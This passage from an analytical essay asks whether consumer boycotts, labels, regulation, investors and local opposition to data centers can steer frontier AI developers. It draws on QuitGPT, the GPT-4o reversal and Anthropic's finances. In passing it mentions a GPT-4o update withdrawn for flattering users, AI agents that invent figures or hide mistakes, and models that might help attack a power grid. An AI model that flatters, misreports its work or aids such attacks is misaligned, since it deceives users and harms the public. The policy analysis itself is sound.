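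Bregman's examples are less helpful to his case. He has compared QuitGPT to the Montgomery bus boycott, which was narrow but far from easy and needed a court ruling to reach its goal. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, relays two others, Nestlé and Bud Light. The first Nestlé boycott took about seven years to win a concession, the company's 1984 agreement to follow the World Health Organization's code on marketing infant formula. The 2023 Bud Light boycott cut the beer's American sales by roughly a quarter, but drinkers just bought other beers. Famous successes also can't show that easy boycotts succeed more often than difficult ones, because the many easy boycotts that failed are largely forgotten.

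A MediaPost columnist who had cancelled a subscription argued that boycotts seldom work even when buyers understand the product and have alternatives, and that most AI users lack both advantages. The claim that they lack alternatives seems too pessimistic, since the columnist had moved to Claude without difficulty. But ChatGPT is easy to leave because other companies sell nearly the same thing, so the boycott that attracts the most people also requires the least change from the industry.

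That doesn't matter much if the aim is to punish OpenAI for its politics. Frank van Harmelen, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, thinks the campaign could be useful because OpenAI cares about its image as much as Shell does, according to VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026). In the same article, Bregman calls Anthropic significantly better than OpenAI and says it has proved it has principles. He is asking people to prefer one frontier developer to another, which they can do without affecting how fast either develops AI.

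A large buyer could put more money at stake than an individual subscriber. One organiser collected 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel an OpenAI contract that QuitGPT values at more than $1 million a year. That equals about 4,200 individual subscriptions. But the university would probably still want AI tools, so it too might just switch suppliers.

### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

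OpenAI had already given in to its customers once, much faster than most companies do. On 7 August 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o's warm, talkative style, and some used it for creative writing or treated it as a companion. They complained that GPT-5 was cold and gave shorter answers, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so within a week.

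This revolt changed a product decision more clearly than QuitGPT has. Nobody else had a strong reason to demand GPT-4o's return, and no law required it. OpenAI could also bring it back cheaply, since the model already existed and only needed computers to run on. The company then made GPT-5 warmer. It later said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and gave users more control over their tone.

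These customers objected to losing an AI model and wanted more of the technology, so this was not consumer refusal in the sense used here. They also pushed OpenAI in a direction that worried many critics of AI. In April 2025, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and doctors and researchers were concerned about people who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Customers can influence how developers tune a model, but they may not ask for a safer one.

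The victory was also temporary. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. The lasting effect was on the style of later models, a design change but hardly a new line of research.

### Marks for human-made work

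Other people who object to AI want to avoid what it produces. By March 2026, there were at least eight rival labels for identifying books, pictures or other work as human-made or AI-free. The labels differ mainly in how much checking they involve.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To use it, an author registers a book and signs an agreement stating that a human wrote the text, although minor help from tools such as spelling checkers is allowed. Readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild relies on the author's word, but it owns the trademark and can take action against anyone who misuses it.

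Anyone can put a "Not By AI" badge on a website if they judge that humans made at least 90% of the content. Books By People, a British company, tries to do more. It certifies publishers rather than individual books, asking how they deal with AI and checking samples of what they publish.

Claims that a work was made without AI are harder to check than non-GMO claims. A laboratory can often find altered DNA in an ingredient, but AI-detection software can flag human writing and miss AI text that a writer has edited to avoid detection. No routine test could show whether a cow had received rBST either, so dairies relied on signed statements from farmers. Those statements were enough to change the milk supply, but only after large retailers insisted on milk from untreated cows. No book or film distributor of comparable size has demanded human-made work from all its suppliers.

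The marks are also too new to show whether buyers will pay more. In experiments, people who believe AI made a picture often rate it lower than people who see the same picture with a human artist's name. But Knight's fruit stalls showed that such opinions are a poor guide to what people buy. A few brands, including Aerie, have promised to keep AI out of their advertising, but those promises do not change any AI developer's plans. Even a successful mark could have almost no effect on developers, since novelists who write without AI were never going to bring them much revenue. Marked work will probably become a separate market, as organic food did, with most publishers and advertisers free to use AI for everything else.

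### The EU's labelling duties

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people to disclose some uses of AI, with a short extension for some systems already on the market. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, recording or video of a real person, place or event, must say that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

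Because of these exceptions, readers can't assume that an unlabelled text was written by a person. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it, and the duty to label text doesn't cover novels. People who want to avoid AI will still need voluntary labels, much as European shoppers will need the organic label to avoid gene-edited food.

Refusal did not produce this law either. The European Commission proposed the first version of the disclosure duties in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT existed, to protect people from deception. No consumers were boycotting generative AI then. Campaigns such as QuitGPT might still make future laws more likely, as the refusal of CFC sprays probably did, but they have not led to a comparable law so far.

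The marking duties may have some effect on research. A mark has to survive when somebody crops a picture or rewrites a paragraph. This is technically difficult, and every large provider now has a legal reason to work on it. Google had introduced its own invisible watermark, SynthID, in 2023, so the law did not start this work. The law also does not restrict the main line of research, because a developer can build a more powerful model as long as it marks what the model generates.

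### Marcus and the demand for a different kind of AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, wants a boycott that would affect research itself. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), published on 9 September, he argues that the leading companies are building something they admit is dangerous, without public consent or a serious plan to control it. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had just written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he worries about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure.

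Marcus objects to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text according to probabilities learned from huge amounts of writing. He considers them too unreliable to trust with power over the world. Older kinds of AI, such as route planners, follow fixed rules and have never unexpectedly broken into a website. Marcus wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI they can't trust, and either make language models reliable or start again with deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. He would lift the boycott if the companies solved the problem, and does not want a permanent ban.

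If companies started over with deterministic systems and kept at it, that would be redirection by the definition used here. But determinism doesn't guarantee reliability, since a language model made to give the same answer every time can still be wrong. A route planner is safe largely because it can do so little. Building a system that is both dependable and as capable as a language model is harder, and Marcus acknowledges that the industry doesn't know how to do it.

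Marcus's demand is also harder to meet than the one Spira made of Revlon. Spira asked for a specific amount of money for a specific purpose. Marcus asks for a pause until developers can ensure that their models are trustworthy, and they could argue for years about what counts as trustworthy. Complying would also interrupt the developers' main business, while Revlon never had to interrupt its own.

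Marcus expects people to object that China would carry on regardless, and answers that the US and China should make a deal, which would have to come from their governments. He would prefer the US government to act, and turns to a boycott as a last resort because he has lost faith that it will. His position therefore overlaps with the view that refusal matters mainly when it leads to a law.

No one has published figures on how many people have followed Marcus's advice to give up all generative AI. The app data for QuitGPT can't measure this, because someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is taking part in Bregman's boycott but still using generative AI. Many people now use generative AI for work or study, and software companies have built it into search engines and word processors. No frontier developer is known to have dropped a line of research because of either campaign.

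## Whether frontier AI developers depend on consumers enough to be steered

In 2023, before anyone had organised a large boycott of AI, Harrison argued that campaigns against companies were unlikely to stop its development, for three reasons. Developers were not building models for near-term profit, so losing customers would not deter them. AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover. Many of the best models were free, so their users had no payment to withhold. He thought such campaigns might still persuade companies to adopt particular safety policies.

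Harrison was describing an industry that sold very little. OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022, but by late 2026 it was taking in about $50 billion a year. Whether his reasons still hold depends largely on who the paying customers are.

### Who pays for frontier AI

At the start of 2026, consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and businesses about 40%. By August, businesses provided more than half, months earlier than the company had expected, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In July, five months after QuitGPT began, consumer revenue still grew 20% from June, while business revenue grew 32%. OpenAI's Greg Brockman confirmed in November that businesses provided the larger share, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). A boycott would now have to remove more than a fifth of consumer revenue to cut OpenAI's total revenue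 by 10%.

Anthropic depends on consumers much less. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market research profile. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%. On average, a large customer spent about $2.2 million and a small one about $230, so losing one large customer would reduce revenue as much as losing more than 9,000 small ones.

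If a quarter of the small customers left, Anthropic would lose 6.5% of its revenue, which it would regain in less than three weeks at its third-quarter growth rate. This overstates what consumers could do, because the 40 million small customers include developers and small firms. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

These figures do not show how much governments pay. OpenAI's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth at most 0.4% of what the company now earns in a year, though later agreements may be larger.

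### Harrison's reasons in late 2026

The first reason has weakened the most. On 3 December, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue", meaning that money counts for less the later it arrives. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, adds that revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal target and that OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027. OpenAI therefore has good reason to worry about losing customers. But Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay" before offering a new capability to everyone. The need for revenue gives the most influence to the customers who spend the most, and few of them are taking part in boycotts.

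Harrison's second reason still holds. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies buy AI for their own systems and products. The accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and Deloitte's clients can't easily tell which work Claude helped with.

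Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users still pay nothing, as Harrison's third reason would suggest. When they leave, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue and saves the cost of answering them. This may be changing, because OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version. If advertising becomes a large business, OpenAI will lose revenue when free users leave.

### Computers paid for in advance

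Developers train new models and serve customers on the same kinds of computers, which they reserve years ahead. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value.

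Fixed costs like these mean lost sales do more damage, because the company has to pay for the computers whether or not anyone uses them. But they also weaken the link between sales and research, because if customers left, Anthropic could use the idle computers to train models until its money ran out.

In the third quarter it had the opposite problem. It spent $5 billion renting computers at short notice, which cost much more than those it had reserved in advance, and this was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. A developer that is short of computers can give a departing customer's share to someone else, which has the same effect as leakage but doesn't require the price to fall.

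### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). About a hundred people protested outside its offices that day (AFP, *'We don’t want to die'*, 2026). The shares still closed 17% above their offer price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

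The public can now buy shares in Anthropic but can't control it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board. Broccardo and colleagues' case for voting instead of boycotting fails here because the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

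A public share price could still give campaigners some influence. King found that continuing news coverage of a boycott lowered the target's share price, and a lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later. But investors can also push a company against what campaigners want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, argues that the filing played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. Developers' need for sales and capital has made them easier to influence, but mainly for people who want them to grow.

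Employees may have more influence than small shareholders. The filing warns that staff who joined for the company's safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. One of Harrison's own examples of successful pressure also came from employees. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

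### Five conditions that help refusal

The earlier cases suggest that refusal has the best chance when buyers can see the technology in what they buy and can replace it cheaply. It also helps if a few large buyers control access to the public, if regulators or local governments can block the technology, and if no other customers are eager to buy what the refusers give up. A "yes" in the table favours the refusers.

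| Case | Visible to the buyer | Replaceable | Sold through concentrated buyers | Open to veto | Free of other eager customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM potatoes in North America | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Milk from rBST-treated cows in the US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear electricity | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fur | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, until Asian demand fell |
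| Glyphosate | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

GM potatoes come closest to meeting all five conditions and are the clearest case of buyers ending a line of research without a law. Treated milk differs mainly in the last column, because the hormone still had buyers abroad. Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and several ratings are debatable.

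People know when they open a chatbot, but often can't tell when a company has used AI to write a letter or check a contract.

Customers can easily replace one chatbot with another, but doing without AI altogether is much harder. McDonald's could buy conventional potatoes that made the same chips, whereas a software company that gave up AI would have to pay people to do the work. But Harrison points out that restricting future models wouldn't require anyone to give up existing ones. Buyers could likewise refuse only new models, though no large campaign has asked them to.

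AI sales are concentrated in some respects. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about 25% of its revenue, averaging $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. But no single customer provides more than 10%, and OpenAI has a huge number of individual subscribers.

Local governments can veto a data center, but nobody has to approve research on a new AI model, whereas GM crops needed regulators' approval before they could be sold. AI does not meet the last condition at all, because companies and governments are buying more of it as fast as developers can supply it.

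### Models that nobody outside can refuse

Developers also use their models to do research. If a new model writes code and plans experiments well, it helps its developer build the next one sooner, even if no one else uses it. Mowshowitz describes this process of AI improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan. On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later it said it had met that definition, a judgment it based on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

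Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Refusal would then lose much of its influence on capability. Monsanto gave up the GM potato because the crop was worth nothing to the company without buyers, but an internal model is valuable to its developer even without customers. People could still reduce the developer's income by refusing the older models on sale, but they could not reject the new one or even judge what it could do.

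Internal use might also leave consumer refusal less time to work. The first Nestlé boycott took about seven years, while Brockman has told OpenAI's staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years, because two years is too long in AI.

The main reply is that investors still need paying customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, and the listing added $81.3 billion. Without revenue, this would cover its computing commitments for a little over two years, excluding salaries and all other costs. The payments rise after the first year, to an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. No developer could make payments that large for long without sales, and investors would probably stop lending long before the money ran out.

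The reply is right about customers in general, but it does not show that consumers are more important. Businesses could provide the money by buying older models. A developer could also sell things its internal models had helped to make. Anthropic already has a small team using Claude to design computer chips, and a life sciences laboratory of its own. If a hidden model helped to discover a drug, few patients would refuse the drug for that reason. So developers that used models internally would still need sales, but objectors would find it harder to know what to stop buying.

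### If one developer slows down

A boycott of one developer would probably send business customers to its rivals, as QuitGPT did with individual customers. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

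If consumers boycotted every American developer, customers could still turn to Chinese models. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The American coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American hosting companies offer the newer Kimi K3. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it, so customers can keep using it even if its developer gives in to a boycott.

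Developers use the same argument to explain why they can't stop. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. If Anthropic believes this, it would continue its main line of research even if it expected to lose a large share of its sales.

Open-weight models still trail the best American ones by some months, and their developers learn partly from what the leaders do, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers might too. A delay can also be worthwhile even if someone else eventually builds the same thing. Harrison thought the United States had enough control over advanced chips to impose a temporary pause on its own. But the government would have to impose that pause, and the pause would have to last long enough for other countries to agree to something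 more permanent.

Competition is much less of an obstacle for campaigners who want a different kind of AI than for those who want less of it. Aghion and colleagues found that competition strengthens the influence of buyers' values on research, and developers that sell nearly the same chatbot compete closely. Anthropic has already tried to win customers by promising not to put advertisements in Claude. If enough customers would pay more for a demonstrably safer model, competing developers would have a reason to build one.

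### Buyers who could act like supermarkets

The cloud marketplaces most closely resemble the supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft decide which models their business customers can easily buy. But they have strong reasons to keep selling Claude. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing. Google is also one of its investors. The supermarkets that dropped GM tomato purée were not also suppliers to the company that made it.

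Large employers spend enough on AI that they could influence its developers. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in a year. Employers buy AI because they expect it to save money or improve their work, so they are unlikely to give it up on principle. They could more easily set conditions, such as independent testing or a record of everything an AI agent does, and choose the developer that meets them.

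Public agencies can also set conditions, and they have other powers. In the best-known attempt so far, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse and punished Anthropic for imposing limits, which goes against what most campaigners want. A health service or tax office might instead demand limits, because its mistakes could harm the people it serves.

Schools and universities bring in less money. If each contract were worth $1 million a year, as QuitGPT estimates for the University of Edinburgh, about 500 universities would have to cancel to cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue. Schools and universities could influence what students come to see as acceptable, but that would take much longer to affect research.

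Insurers might matter more than any of these, even though they buy little AI. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports Anthropic's warning that AI agents could create liabilities insurance doesn't cover. It is also unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. If insurers excluded such losses or charged more for some models than others, thousands of businesses would have the same reason to prefer a more reliable model. This would not be consumer refusal, because insurers would be acting on expected losses rather than principle. But campaigners could help by publicising failures and supporting the lawsuits that make them expensive.

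### Votes against data centers

Local opposition to data centers is the nearest parallel to the fight over nuclear plants. In both cases, people with little power as customers can object to a large building near their homes. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one vote in its House of passing one.

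Opponents stopped or delayed 45 data center projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). This was fewer than before, but still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. There were 843 opposition groups in 49 states. The totals include projects that were only delayed, and a company that loses one site may build on another.

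On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centers appeared on ballots in ten states. Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, though some of the votes were only advisory (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several towns in Ohio banned data centers outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Two weeks later, Sam Altman said that Silicon Valley's pitch for AI had missed the mark (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*).

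*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among the voters' concerns, so they were not necessarily refusing AI. A developer could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, without changing its research. Data centers are easier to move than nuclear plants because they can serve customers thousands of miles away.

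Even so, this opposition affects developers' supply of computers, which boycotts barely touch. Anthropic's third quarter shows how expensive it is to run short of computers, and delays across the country would raise costs for every developer that builds there, as they did for the builders of nuclear plants. Campaigners may be less pleased that a shortage would also give developers more reason to look for ways to build equally capable models with fewer computers. Those methods would remain useful after the shortage ended.

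### Halting research, redirecting it or changing products

Consumer refusal is least likely to work for people who want to halt frontier research. Customers, including businesses that profit from AI, would have to leave every developer at once, with no new customers replacing them. Protests and boycotts might still contribute to a law or an international agreement, and limits on data centers might slow research, but neither would work mainly through lost sales.

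Shifting research toward reliability and safety is more realistic, because some large buyers already want part of it. A bank has little use for an agent that invents figures or hides its mistakes, whatever the bank thinks about the future of AI. Because of this demand, developers would do much of the research without a campaign. A model that is reliable for customers could still be unsafe for everyone else, for example if it followed a user's instructions perfectly and helped that user attack a power grid. A more dependable model would also probably sell better and bring in more money for frontier research. A campaign would add most by demanding safety work that paying customers have no reason to request, as Spira did when he asked Revlon for a specific sum.

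Consumers can most easily change how a developer offers its products. OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract within three days and brought back GPT-4o within a week, and it gave up little in either case. A developer can also meet demands about advertising, privacy or how a chatbot treats children without changing its research.

The case that refusal can steer AI developers would be stronger if a developer cancelled or postponed a training run and recorded lost customers as the reason in its internal documents. It would also be stronger if sales fell across all developers and they then ordered fewer computers. If large buyers began to require particular safety tests, and developers then moved staff and money to the research needed to pass them, that would suggest that institutions can redirect AI development as food companies redirected potato development. The case would be weaker if a developer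 kept its best models to itself for a year or more and investors continued to fund it.
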